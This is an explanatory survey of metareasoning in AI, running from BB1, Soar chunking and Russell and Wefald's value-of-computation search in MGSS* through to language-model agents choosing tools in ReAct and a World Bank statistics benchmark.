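BB1, which Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford described in 1985, is a blackboard system. In such systems, specialist modules build up a solution on a shared data structure, the blackboard, and a scheduler decides which module runs next. *The Blackboard Is Back* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that BB1 put its control decisions on a second blackboard, where it built an explicit plan for solving the problem. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, report that BB1 could combine such planning with opportunistic changes of focus and with reasoning from goals. Ingrand and Georgeff, defending a rival design, objected that most blackboard systems spend a lot of time reconsidering every pending task on every cycle and can't interrupt an action once it has started.

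### An impasse in Soar

Soar deliberates when it reaches a decision that its existing knowledge can't settle. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) present it as an architecture for general intelligence, meant to handle everything from routine tasks to very difficult open-ended ones. Soar treats every task as a search. It starts in some state and applies operators, each producing a new state, until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal.

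Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. Some rules propose operators, and others express preferences, for example that one operator is better than another. A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. This resembles Genesereth's scheme for MRS, but the two systems differ when the preferences leave several candidates. The MRS scheduler runs any one of them. Soar does this only if its rules have marked the candidates as equally good. Otherwise it reaches an impasse and automatically sets up a subgoal to resolve it.

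Laird and colleagues use the eight puzzle as an example. Eight numbered tiles sit on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the blank space until they reach a given arrangement. Suppose the board looks like this:

```
Now:   2 8 3      Goal:  1 2 3
       1 6 4             8 _ 4
       7 _ 5             7 6 5
```

Three moves are possible: the 7 can move right, the 5 can move left, or the 6 can move down. If Soar has no rule for choosing among them, it proceeds as follows:

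1. Its rules propose all three moves, and no preference separates them.
2. Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to choose a move.
3. While working on the subgoal, it tries each move on an imagined board. Say its rules give a move +1 for putting a tile where it belongs and −1 for taking a tile out of its proper place. Moving the 6 scores +1, and the other two moves score −1 each.
4. Soar records a preference for moving the 6. This resolves the impasse, so it discards the subgoal and makes the move on the real board.

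Working on the subgoal is meta-level reasoning, since it concerns which move to make, but Soar uses the same kinds of states, operators and rules as for any other goal. If Soar lacks the knowledge to evaluate a move, it reaches another impasse and sets up a further subgoal. Subgoals can also address other gaps in knowledge, such as how to carry out an operator that Soar has already selected.

### Storing the result as a rule

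When a subgoal produces a result, Soar can save it as a new rule, in a process called chunking. It traces which facts from before the impasse led to the result. These facts become the rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. In the puzzle, the new rule might read:

> **If** one move would put a tile where it belongs, and the other moves would take tiles out of place,
> **then** prefer the first move.

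The rule omits the positions of the other five tiles because they had no effect on the scores, so it can apply to boards that Soar has never seen. The next time a board matches the rule, the rule supplies the preference, and Soar chooses a move without an impasse or a subgoal.

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) showed in *Chunking in Soar* that a program could acquire search-control knowledge in this way. Chunking resembles the compiling that Genesereth wanted for MRS, except that Soar does it while running, using decisions it has just worked out.

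A learned rule carries over any flaws in the reasoning that produced it. Solving the eight puzzle sometimes requires moving a tile out of its proper place. The scoring method in the example ignores this, so the new rule will repeat its shortsighted preference without reexamining it. Chunking can also produce rules that are too general, and Laird and colleagues acknowledged that Soar could not yet recover from such errors.

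### Learned rules that slow the system down

Laird and colleagues studied chunking on several tasks, including the eight puzzle, tic-tac-toe and R1-Soar. R1-Soar reproduced about a quarter of the functions of R1, an industrial expert system that configured computers. The researchers found that learning on one task could improve performance on related tasks, and that Soar could benefit from a new rule later in the same attempt.

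The benefit of chunking in Soar depends on whether researchers measure steps or running time. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, regarded it as well established that chunking reduces the number of subproblems Soar has to solve and the number of steps within each one. But they found that total running time sometimes got much worse, even as the number of steps fell.

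Soar has to check which of its rules apply as it works. Some learned rules have conditions that can match the stored facts in a great many ways, and searching through the combinations takes a lot of computation. Tambe and colleagues called these rules "expensive chunks".

Suppose a subgoal takes 200 units of computation, and the rule learned from it adds one unit to every later decision. If the same choice comes up once every 50 decisions, the rule saves 200 units for every 50 it adds. If the choice comes up once every 500 decisions, the rule adds 500 units to save 200, and Soar would do better to deliberate each time. The rule reduces the number of steps in both cases, so counting steps would make it look useful even when it increases total computation.

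Other learning programs had the same trouble, which Steve Minton had identified in 1988 as the "utility problem". Some slowed down within their first hundred problems. Even rules that each take little time to check can slow a program down if it accumulates enough of them.

Using a single learned rule can take more computation than solving the original problem did. To prevent this, Tambe and colleagues proposed restricting what a rule's conditions can express, so that checking any rule takes only a limited amount of work. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* points out that the restricted system may need many more rules to represent the same task.

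### When each system deliberates

When several options are available and nothing settles the choice, PRS deliberates only if a programmer has supplied a meta-level plan for that kind of situation. Otherwise it quickly picks an option at random and continues. Soar deliberates whenever its rules fail to settle the choice, even in situations nobody anticipated, which delays action for an unpredictable length of time.

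PRS suits the shuttle, where a late decision can be dangerous and engineers have already written procedures for most faults. It is less suited to unfamiliar problems, because programmers can't write a selection plan for a choice they haven't foreseen. Soar can work out such a choice for itself, and because of chunking it may not have to do so again, whereas Meta Selector has to run every time the same conflict arises.

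The early work gives little evidence of whether Soar could have handled a failing thruster. In 1987, Laird and colleagues still listed interaction with an external environment among the major features that Soar lacked, and the puzzles they used did not change while it was reasoning. Soar has since gained several components, including reinforcement learning and a spatial visual system, according to the *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

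These early versions of PRS and Soar did not routinely estimate whether a particular deliberation would be worth the time it took. The PRS interpreter started a meta-level plan when the plan's condition matched, and Soar set up a subgoal when it reached an impasse. Ingrand and Georgeff hoped to add estimation methods, including Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's, to PRS as further meta-level plans.

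## Putting a value on a computation: the game player MGSS*

People wrote the numbers that TEIRESIAS used to judge how useful a rule was likely to be. PRS and Soar mostly did without such numbers. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald wanted the program itself to calculate the value of a computation, based on the decision that the computation might improve.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treat each step of a search as a decision, just as an action in the world is. The agent should therefore choose its computations the way it would choose actions under decision theory, by expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003) explain in their tutorial, *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, that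 a physical action changes the world directly, whereas a computation affects the outcome only through the physical action the agent eventually takes.

I. J. Good had proposed controlling chess search this way in 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). He later used the term "type II rationality" for choosing well when deliberation uses up time or other resources.

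### What one more look is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. The agent can find out which, but doing so subtracts 1 from the value it receives.

Without looking, the agent should choose A, because B is worth only 9 on average. If it looks, half the time it discovers that B is worth 14 and takes B. The other half of the time it discovers that B is worth 4 and takes A, as it would have done anyway. The average is 12, and subtracting 1 for looking leaves 11. Looking is therefore worth 1 more than choosing A straight away.

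The general formula makes the same comparison. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, sets out the derivation, which uses these symbols:

- *S* is a computation the agent could carry out, and |*S*| is how long it takes.
- *α* is the action the agent would take if it stopped thinking now.
- *αₛ* is the action it would take after carrying out *S*.
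- *U*(*a*) is the utility of taking action *a* without any delay.
- *TC*(*t*) is the utility lost by waiting for a time *t*.

If the agent acts now, it gets *U*(*α*). If it carries out *S* and then acts, it gets *U*(*αₛ*) minus the cost of the delay. The value of the computation, *V*(*S*), is the difference:

> *V*(*S*) = *U*(*αₛ*) − *U*(*α*) − *TC*(|*S*|)

The agent can't use this formula directly, because it doesn't know the true utilities and can't tell what *S* will reveal until it has carried it out. It has to average over the possible results. Let *P*(*e*) be the probability that the computation gives the result *e*, and let *Û*(*a* | *e*) be the agent's estimate of the utility of action *a* once it has seen that result. After seeing *e*, the agent will take whichever action has the highest estimate. The expected value of the computation is therefore:

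> *E*[*V*(*S*)] = Σ *P*(*e*) × [ max *Û*(*a* | *e*) − *Û*(*α* | *e*) ] − *TC*(|*S*|)

The sum is over all possible results, and the maximum is over all available actions. In the example, *α* is option A. The result "B is worth 14" contributes ½ × (14 − 10) = 2, and the result "B is worth 4" contributes ½ × (10 − 10) = 0. Subtracting the cost of 1 gives an expected value of 1, as before.

Both terms in the brackets use the agent's estimates after the computation. This matters when the computation concerns the action the agent already favors. Suppose the agent examines A more closely, finds that it is worth only 6, and switches to B, which is worth 9. The agent gains 3, because A would have delivered 6 no matter how highly the agent had rated it before.

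A computation can be very informative and still have no value. If B were worth either 4 or 9, the agent would choose A whatever it learned, so it shouldn't spend any time finding out which. The only results that add value are those that change the agent's choice, either by raising an alternative above *α* or by dropping *α* below the best alternative.

The derivation also simplifies by assuming that the loss from thinking depends only on how much time passes, not on which action the agent is considering or what it is thinking about. That is reasonable for a game played against a clock, but less so for an agent that controls a chemical plant, an example in Farquhar (2004), *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*, because delay does much more harm when a vessel is about to explode.

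### Two assumptions that make the value computable

In most problems, one computation leads to others. A chess program that examines a reply, for example, will probably examine the reply to that reply before it moves. To value a single computation exactly, the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow, how likely each sequence is, and which action it would lead to. This could take far more work than solving the original problem.

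Russell and Wefald avoided the calculation with two assumptions:

- **The meta-greedy assumption:** the agent compares only individual computations and picks the one that looks best, without planning a sequence of them.
- **The single-step assumption:** when the agent values a computation, it supposes that it will act immediately afterwards.

The single-step assumption affects only how the agent values each computation. After carrying one out, the agent repeats the same calculation with its new estimates, and it may continue for thousands of steps before acting.

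### How MGSS* chooses what to search

Russell and Wefald tested these ideas in MGSS*, a program named after the meta-greedy and single-step assumptions. It plays Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs and capturing each other's. Like most game programs, MGSS* builds a tree of possible moves and replies. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is without looking further ahead.

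The usual method at the time was alpha-beta search. It examines every line of play to a fixed depth, except for branches that it can prove irrelevant to the choice of move. MGSS* has no fixed depth. Before each step it decides which position to examine next, or whether to stop and move:

1. It considers the positions at the ends of the current tree. Expanding one of these means generating and scoring every position that could follow it by a single move.
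2. For each position, it estimates how much the expansion would improve its eventual move, then subtracts the cost of the time.
3. It expands the position with the highest net value and updates the scores of the moves above it in the tree.
4. It repeats these steps until no expansion has a positive net value, then plays the move with the highest score.

MGSS* predicts how much an expansion might change a position's score, using statistics gathered in advance from Othello positions. These statistics compare a position's score with the score of the best position that follows it, and they give a probability for each possible new score. MGSS* then works out how each new score would affect the choice of move.

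Suppose the program has two moves, with these scores:

```
Move A: 5    (the current best)
Move B: 2
    opponent's reply c: 2
    opponent's reply d: 9
```

Move B scores 2 because the program assumes its opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose that, based on the statistics, there is a 20 percent chance that expanding the position after reply *c* would raise its score to 7, and that otherwise its score would stay below 5. With *c* at 7 and *d* at 9, move B would score 7, which is 2 better than move A. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the time an expansion takes is valued at 0.1, the net value is 0.3, and the program should consider expanding *c*.

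Expanding *d* has no benefit, because the opponent can still choose *c* and hold move B to 2 or less. If *d* had a score of 4 instead of 9, expanding *c* would be pointless too. Even if *c* rose above 4, the opponent would choose *d*, so move B could never score more than 4.

MGSS* tests for positions that can't affect its choice and ignores them. This reduces the meta-level work, since the program doesn't have to calculate a value for those positions. Russell and Wefald proved results about which positions are irrelevant, which let them keep the algorithm's overhead low.

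### Results in Othello

Russell and Wefald report that MGSS* "soundly beats" alpha-beta search and expands significantly fewer nodes (positions in the tree) when both use the same evaluation function. The most detailed figures come from a later version, which Russell describes in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*. The paper dates from about 1990 but went online in 2013.

Russell called the later version MGSS2. MGSS* always generates every position that follows the one it is expanding, even if the first few show that the rest can't matter. MGSS2 generates them one at a time and decides after each whether another is worth the time.

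This requires an estimate for a position that the program has only partly examined. Suppose the program has scored all but one of the opponent's replies, and the lowest score is 3. If the last reply is equally likely to score 1 or 5, the position is worth 2 on average, because the opponent will choose the 1 if it is available and the 3 otherwise. MGSS2 calculates such averages from the probability distribution of the scores it has not yet computed.

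Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta searches of two fixed depths, from randomly generated starting positions:

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, alpha-beta used about 60 times as many nodes as MGSS2. The wins are weaker evidence, because if two players were equally strong, a given one would still score 6–2 or better in about one in seven eight-game matches. Russell also adjusted the cost of time in each match until his program played at least as well as its opponent, so the matches mainly measure how much search MGSS2 needs to play at a given level.

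Counting nodes also leaves out the work of choosing them. Alpha-beta chooses its next node with almost no calculation, whereas MGSS2 evaluates a complicated formula. Russell reduced that work with precomputed tables and approximations, but the published results don't include running times. If choosing a node took 60 times as long as examining it, MGSS2 would lose its advantage at depth 6.

Russell called the results preliminary and expected larger gains in more complex games such as Go. Othello programmers didn't widely adopt the method. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, which lists MGSS* as an alternative, alpha-beta and its variants still dominate Othello search.

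### When one look is never enough

Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". A small example shows how it fails.

Suppose option A is again worth 10. Option B is now the contents of two closed boxes, one red and one blue, each equally likely to hold 0 or 6. Looking in a box subtracts 0.1 from the value the agent receives. B is worth 6 on average, so the agent starts out preferring A.

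If the agent looks in the red box and finds 6, the average value of B rises to 9, because the blue box adds 3 on average. If it finds 0, the average falls to 3. Both values are less than 10, so neither result changes the choice. The same is true of looking only in the blue box. Under the single-step assumption, every look is therefore worth −0.1, and the agent chooses A without looking.

A better plan is to look in the red box, and then in the blue box only if the red one holds 6. A quarter of the time, the agent finds 6 in both boxes and gains 2 by choosing B, which is then worth 12, so the average gain is 0.5. The agent always loses 0.1 by looking in the red box, and half the time it loses another 0.1 by looking in the blue one, so it loses 0.15 on average. The plan is therefore worth 0.35 more than choosing A immediately.

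MGSS* can make the same mistake in a game. In the Othello example, suppose replies *c* and *d* score 2 and 4, and move A scores 5. Expanding *c* alone can't raise move B's score above 4, and expanding *d* alone can't raise it above 2. MGSS* therefore gives each expansion a benefit of zero, although B would be the better move if both replies turned out to score 7.

The single-step assumption can make an agent stop computing too early, but never makes it compute for longer than it should. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever an agent using this assumption would continue computing, the best possible policy would continue too.

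### Treating thought as a sequence of decisions

Hay and colleagues, who included Russell, dealt with the problem by valuing whole policies for computing instead of single steps. They formulated metareasoning as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made one after another, in which each decision affects the situation the agent faces next. It has four parts:

- The **state** consists of the results of all the computations so far.
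- The available **actions** are the remaining computations, along with the action of stopping.
- Each computation has a **cost**, *c*, and moves the agent to a new state that depends on the result.
- When the agent stops, it receives the expected utility of whichever option looks best at that point.

A policy specifies what to do in every state. If *N* is the number of computations the agent carries out before it stops, the best policy is the one that maximizes the average of:

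> (expected utility of the option that looks best at the end) − *c* × *N*

For the two boxes, the agent can find this policy by working backwards from the states in which it has seen everything. The table gives the average payoff from each choice, leaving out costs the agent has already paid:

| What the agent has seen | Stop now | Look in another box | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, each with 6 | 12 | none left | stop |
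| Both boxes, at least one with 0 | 10 | none left | stop |
| One box, with 6 | 10 | 10.9 | look |
| One box, with 0 | 10 | 9.9 | stop |
| Nothing | 10 | 10.35 | look |

The 10.9 is the average of 12 and 10, minus 0.1 for the look. The 10.35 is the average of 10.9 and 10, minus another 0.1. The opening look now has a positive value, which it did not have under the single-step assumption.

One unexpected consequence of this formulation is that the value of a computation can depend on an option the computation has nothing to do with. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent has a risky option worth −1.5 or 1.5, a safer option worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback of known value. Checking either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should check the risky option, because it would keep the safer one even if that turned out to be worth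 only 0.25. If the fallback is worth 1, the agent should check the safer option, because it would switch to the fallback if the safer option turned out to be worth 0.25. Since the better check depends on the fallback's value, giving each computation a fixed score can't produce the right choice in both cases.

A well-designed agent's computations may also cost more in total than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and a simulator can test another option that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. After equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent knows no more than it did at the start. If the first simulation was worth its cost, the next one is too, however many the agent has already run. There is no upper limit on how long this can last, but long runs are unlikely. Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations is at most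 the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation.

### A test in Go

Working backwards through every state is possible for two boxes but not for a game. Hay and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, the "blinkered" policy, which values a computation by allowing for any number of future computations, all about the same option. Both boxes belong to option B, so the blinkered policy finds the right plan in that example. It can still undervalue a computation that is useful only in combination with computations about a different option.

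Hay and colleagues tested a related method in Go. Many Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by playing out thousands of simulated games. A popular rule called UCT decided which line of play to simulate next. UCT comes from the mathematics of a gambler who must learn which slot machine pays best while losing money on the bad ones. Hay and colleagues objected that losing a simulated game does no more harm than winning one, so a program has no reason to avoid simulating moves that look bad. The slot-machine rules also don't specify when to stop simulating and make a move.

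Their program used estimates of the value of information to choose which of its immediate moves to simulate. It still used UCT deeper in the tree, because they had no better method to propose. It stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves.

The opponent was a version of Pachi, an open-source Go program, that used UCT throughout. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the new method won 64 percent of 1,000 games. The advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves. It also shrank when simulations were plentiful, because saving some then made little difference.

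The 64 percent comes from the experiment that Hay and colleagues used to choose the stopping threshold, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the method performs. They also left out Pachi's engines that were stronger than the UCT engine, because the extra features in those engines would have obscured the effect they wanted to measure.

### Learning the value in advance

Russell had suggested that programs could learn the value of a computation from experience when no convenient formula exists. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) developed a general method for this in *Learning to select computations*. They observed that, in problems where more computation never makes the expected decision worse, the benefit of starting to compute is at least that of carrying out one computation and then acting, and at most that of learning everything without having to compute. Both bounds are easier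 to calculate than the benefit itself.

Their method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture:

> *w₁* × (gain from this computation alone)
> + *w₂* × (gain from learning everything)
> + *w₃* × (gain from learning everything relevant to this computation)
> − *w₄* × (cost of this computation)

The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* add up to 1. The cost has a weight of at least 1 because a computation that leads to others also incurs their costs.

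In the box example, looking in the red box gains nothing by itself, but learning the contents of both boxes would gain 0.5. Suppose *w₁* and *w₂* are both ½, *w₃* is 0 and *w₄* is 1.5. The estimate for the first look is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1, so the agent looks. If it finds 0, no further information can help, so the estimate falls to −0.15 and the agent stops. With these weights, the simple formula makes the right choice in every state.

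Callaway and colleagues found good weights by running many simulated decisions and keeping the settings that gave the best results. The builder does this training before the agent works on real problems. Once deployed, the agent only has to evaluate the formula before each computation. Raja and Lesser also trained a controller in advance, for agents that work together.

One test used problems with two to five options. Each computation simulated one option, and the agent could run at most 24 simulations. These problems were small enough for Callaway and colleagues to calculate the best possible policy. The learned policy scored 0.6535 on average, 99.1 percent of the best possible 0.6596. A meta-greedy agent with the single-step assumption scored 0.60, and an agent that always used all its simulations scored 0.20.

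The meta-greedy agent therefore reached about 91 percent of the optimum despite its flaw. When each simulation reduced the agent's score by 0.03 or more, the learned policy had no advantage over it, because an agent that has reason to run only one or two computations loses little by failing to plan ahead. The blinkered policy scored 0.6559, slightly better than the learned one. But it takes more computation on large problems, and in its original form it doesn't apply to planning, where a single fact can affect the value of several plans.

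### Knowing when to stop

An anytime algorithm always has an answer available, so an agent can stop it at any time, though the answer usually improves if it runs longer. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied planning with such algorithms in the late 1980s. In their approach, as Schut and Wooldridge describe it in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (2002), the agent has a fixed set of decision procedures and knows how the quality of each one's answer depends on the time it receives. The agent divides its time among the procedures to get the best overall result.

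Suppose a delivery robot is planning a route. It has a rough route at the start, and tests have shown how good its routes are, on average, after each second of planning. Each second of delay costs 5 points:

| Seconds of planning | Quality of route | Cost of delay | Quality minus delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 72 | 10 | 62 |
| 3 | 79 | 15 | **64** |
| 4 | 83 | 20 | 63 |
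| 5 | 85 | 25 | 60 |

The robot should plan for three seconds. A fourth second would improve the route by only 4 points, and the delay would subtract 5. If the delivery is urgent and each second of delay subtracts 10 points, the robot should set off after two seconds with a worse route.

A robot that looks only one second ahead would also stop after three seconds, because each second here adds less than the one before. Callaway and colleagues note that the meta-greedy policy is optimal when computation has diminishing returns of this kind. But suppose the quality went from 40 to 42 after one second and then jumped to 70 after two. One second of planning would add 2 points and subtract 5 for the time, so the robot would set off immediately with a score of 40, even though planning for two seconds would have given it 60.

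Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein addressed this problem in 2001. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) describes Hansen and Zilberstein's solution as dynamic programming that looks beyond the next step, for problems in which the agent makes a single decision. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end, and it also solves the problem of the boxes. For the robot, it would start from the longest planning time allowed and work out, for each earlier second, whether stopping or continuing gives the better result.

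The table gives average quality, and a particular run may do better or worse. A robot that decides in advance to plan for three seconds can't stop early if it finds an excellent route after one. It could stop early if it checked its progress, but checking also takes time. Whether checking is better depends on how much the runs vary and how long a check takes.

The gain from better stopping may be modest. Farquhar used sliding-tile puzzles and route-finding problems to test agents that alternate between searching and acting. He compared improvements to three parts of the agent: how it uses search results to choose an action, how it decides what to search next, and how it decides when to stop searching. Improving the first helped most, and improving the other two helped less. He also found that the parts had to work well together.

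### Deciding how to decide

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time. To use its time as well as possible, an agent should therefore work out whether that calculation is worthwhile, which takes another calculation, and so on without end.

Lin and colleagues encountered this regress when they analyzed agents that must plan while the world changes around them, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At every step, the agent either thinks for a moment or takes the action given by its current plan. They proved that finding the best division between thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem with a given algorithm, so the extra work grows at a moderate rate as the problem gets larger.

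They nevertheless concluded that optimal metareasoning is impractical. The extra work is too large to ignore, so the agent would have to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which restarts the regress. Their proof also constructs the metareasoning problem by running the planning algorithm until it finishes, so an agent that did this would solve the planning problem before working out how long to spend on it.

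In practice, designers end the regress by fixing one level in advance. MGSS* calculates the value of each expansion but never checks whether that calculation is worthwhile, just as PRS eventually picks a plan at random if no meta-level plan applies. Fixing a level doesn't guarantee the best use of time, but it makes sense if that level takes much less time than the computations it controls.

Callaway and colleagues measured that proportion in an imagined emergency, in which a tornado is approaching and a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Her one supercomputer can simulate the effect on one city at a time. The penalty is 1 unit for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that suffers heavy damage. Choosing the next simulation with the learned formula took about one millisecond for 10 cities and three milliseconds for 30, whereas each simulation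 took between 15 minutes and 16 hours.

Even when Callaway and colleagues counted a generous 3.6 seconds for each choice, metareasoning took up the time of at most one simulation. However long each simulation took, metareasoning led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. An even division is a weak baseline, since a few simulations may be enough to show that a city is safe. The time for choosing also excludes training, which is worthwhile only if the agent will use the same weights many times.

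The same reply is less convincing for MGSS*, because it makes a choice before every expansion and each expansion takes very little time. Van Harmelen's model of control overhead leads to the same conclusion, because the less work the meta level can save, the less work it can do and still be worthwhile. A more radical reply is to leave the whole question to the designer, who looks for the program that performs best on a given machine. Russell and others call this aim bounded optimality.

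### How hard the best choice is

Even an agent that could ignore the regress might be unable to find the best sequence of computations. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2003 that several basic metareasoning problems are NP-hard, including how to divide a fixed amount of time among anytime algorithms working on different tasks. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

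Dividing time among tasks is hard because an algorithm may improve its answer in jumps. Suppose an agent has 10 seconds for three tasks, each of which earns points only when completed. One takes 6 seconds and earns 10 points, and the other two take 5 seconds and earn 8 points each. The 6-second task earns the most points per second, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, so the agent finishes with 10 points. Completing the other two instead would earn 16. With three tasks the agent can try every combination, but each extra task doubles the number of combinations.

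This is consistent with the finding by Lin and colleagues that metareasoning is only polynomially harder than planning, because they compare metareasoning with a complete run of the planning algorithm, which may already take far more time than the agent has.

Hardness results of this kind concern exact solutions in the worst case, so special cases and approximations may still be tractable. Hay and colleagues found one tractable case, in which an agent compares an option of known value with one it can simulate, and starts with no idea how often the simulated option succeeds. The best policy then never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the utility lost per simulation. When *c* is 0.01, the limit is 22, and a computer can work out the whole policy quickly.

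For larger problems, researchers settle for bounds. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) defines a "static" value, calculated as if the agent will learn nothing more before it acts, and a "dynamic" value, calculated as if it will learn everything. The paper illustrates the difference with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. The agent may enter one room and take only one box. The rooms are equally good if it can't look inside the boxes first, but if it can, the room with five is better, because the best of five boxes usually holds more than the best of two.

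The true value of a move lies between its static and dynamic values whenever the agent will carry out some but not all further computations. Sezener and Dayan used these values to choose simulations, and their methods outperformed several standard forms of Monte Carlo tree search. They also considered searching through sequences of future computations, but pointed out that this would add another meta level and require even more computation.

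Such approximations are harder to compare directly with the optimum on large problems, because the comparison requires the optimal policy. Callaway and colleagues also tested their learned policy on tree-shaped planning problems. On trees of height two and three, it reached 98.4 percent of the optimum. On taller trees, they did not calculate the optimal policy, which would have taken well over six hours, but the learned policy still beat the meta-greedy policy by a margin that grew with tree height.

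## Which tool to call: a test of language models on statistical questions

MGSS* used a formula to choose its next step. In most language-model agents, the model instead reads what has happened so far and writes what to do next.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues described the most common version of this loop in *ReAct* (2022). Each pass has four steps:

1. The model reads the context, which holds the question and all the earlier steps and results.
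2. It writes a "thought", such as a plan or a comment on the last result.
3. It names an action and the action's arguments.
4. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the context.

For questions about Wikipedia, the model could take three actions: search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or end the loop by giving an answer.

Yao and colleagues define a thought as an action that "does not affect the external environment". It changes only the context, and so affects only what the model writes later. Every thought is therefore a computation, but some thoughts are meta-level and others are base-level. "I need to search x, find y, then find z" is meta-level, whereas working out that 1844 is earlier than 1989 is base-level. A model can write both kinds of thought, followed by a tool request, in a single call, so we can't tell from the number of model calls how much reasoning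 it did at each level.

The tool request is the only visible boundary between the meta-level and the base level. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) looks for a boundary inside the model and traces the decision to call a tool to one direction in the model's internal activity. This direction has the same effect across different tools and subjects. The long instructions in an agent's prompt make the model more likely to call a tool, but the content of a particular request can suppress this effect.

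Other designs enforce a separation between the two kinds of work. TECTON, from Alazraki and Rei's *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, first lists candidate tools and then reasons about which to use. In *Bridging Thought and Action*, Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026) describe a robot agent that writes out its sequence of tool calls before it moves. The harness then blocks every tool except the next one in the plan, unless the agent replans. In simulation, the model GPT-OSS-120B completed the hardest task in 8 of 20 attempts without a plan, 10 with a stored plan that it was free to ignore, and 14 when the harness enforced the plan. Mahmud and colleagues treat these numbers only as indications because there were so few attempts.

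The loop doesn't guarantee good choices. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need information from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4 percent correctly. The same model scored 25.7 percent with actions alone and 29.4 percent with reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failures and classed 47 percent as reasoning errors, including runs where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They got their best HotpotQA score, 35.1 percent, by adding a fixed rule that if ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the system took the most common answer from 21 attempts at reasoning without tools.

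*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that alternating thoughts with actions helps in planning tasks. In its experiments with AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, performance depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task.

### Twenty templates and 22 tools

Ferguson and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh more directly tested the choice of tools, which they class as meta-level. They used the division between levels that Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues (2025) had applied to four models in *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models*.

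Ferguson and colleagues wrote 20 question templates about World Bank statistics and filled the gaps with countries, regions, years and indicators, such as total population. The main test used 400 questions, 20 from each template, all with complete data. Answering them takes several steps but no specialist knowledge, and the researchers did not intend them to be very hard.

The models had 22 tools. Seven find and retrieve data, 13 do arithmetic or simple operations on lists, one records a thought, and one submits the final answer. The models were prompted to make a plan and to use a tool whenever one could help with the next step.

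One of the questions is "Which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017?" The intended solution runs as follows:

1. Search the indicators for the words "secondary", "school" and "enrolment", and pick the right one from the results.
2. Look up that indicator's code.
3. Look up the codes of the countries in Western Europe.
4. Retrieve the 2017 value for each country, one call at a time.
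5. Find the maximum of those values.
6. Submit the country it belongs to.

The model chooses each call during the run, based on the question, the tool descriptions and the results so far. It can't retrieve values until it has the codes.

For each template, the researchers specified the "essential actions", the tool calls needed to guarantee a correct answer. A model's precision is the share of its calls that match an essential action, and its recall is the share of essential actions it carried out. Repeating a call lowers precision. Recording a thought or submitting the answer affects neither measure.

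These are the results for three of the eight models, without any examples in the prompt:

| Model | Correct answers | Precision | Recall | Questions with a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 84% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 77% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 34% |

Llama was the largest of the three, with 70 billion parameters, and did worst, mainly because it invented indicator codes and then repeatedly used them in retrievals. Even the smallest Qwen model in the test, with 4 billion parameters, answered 60 percent of the questions correctly. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models did well for their size because they write out their reasoning at length before acting, but didn't test this.

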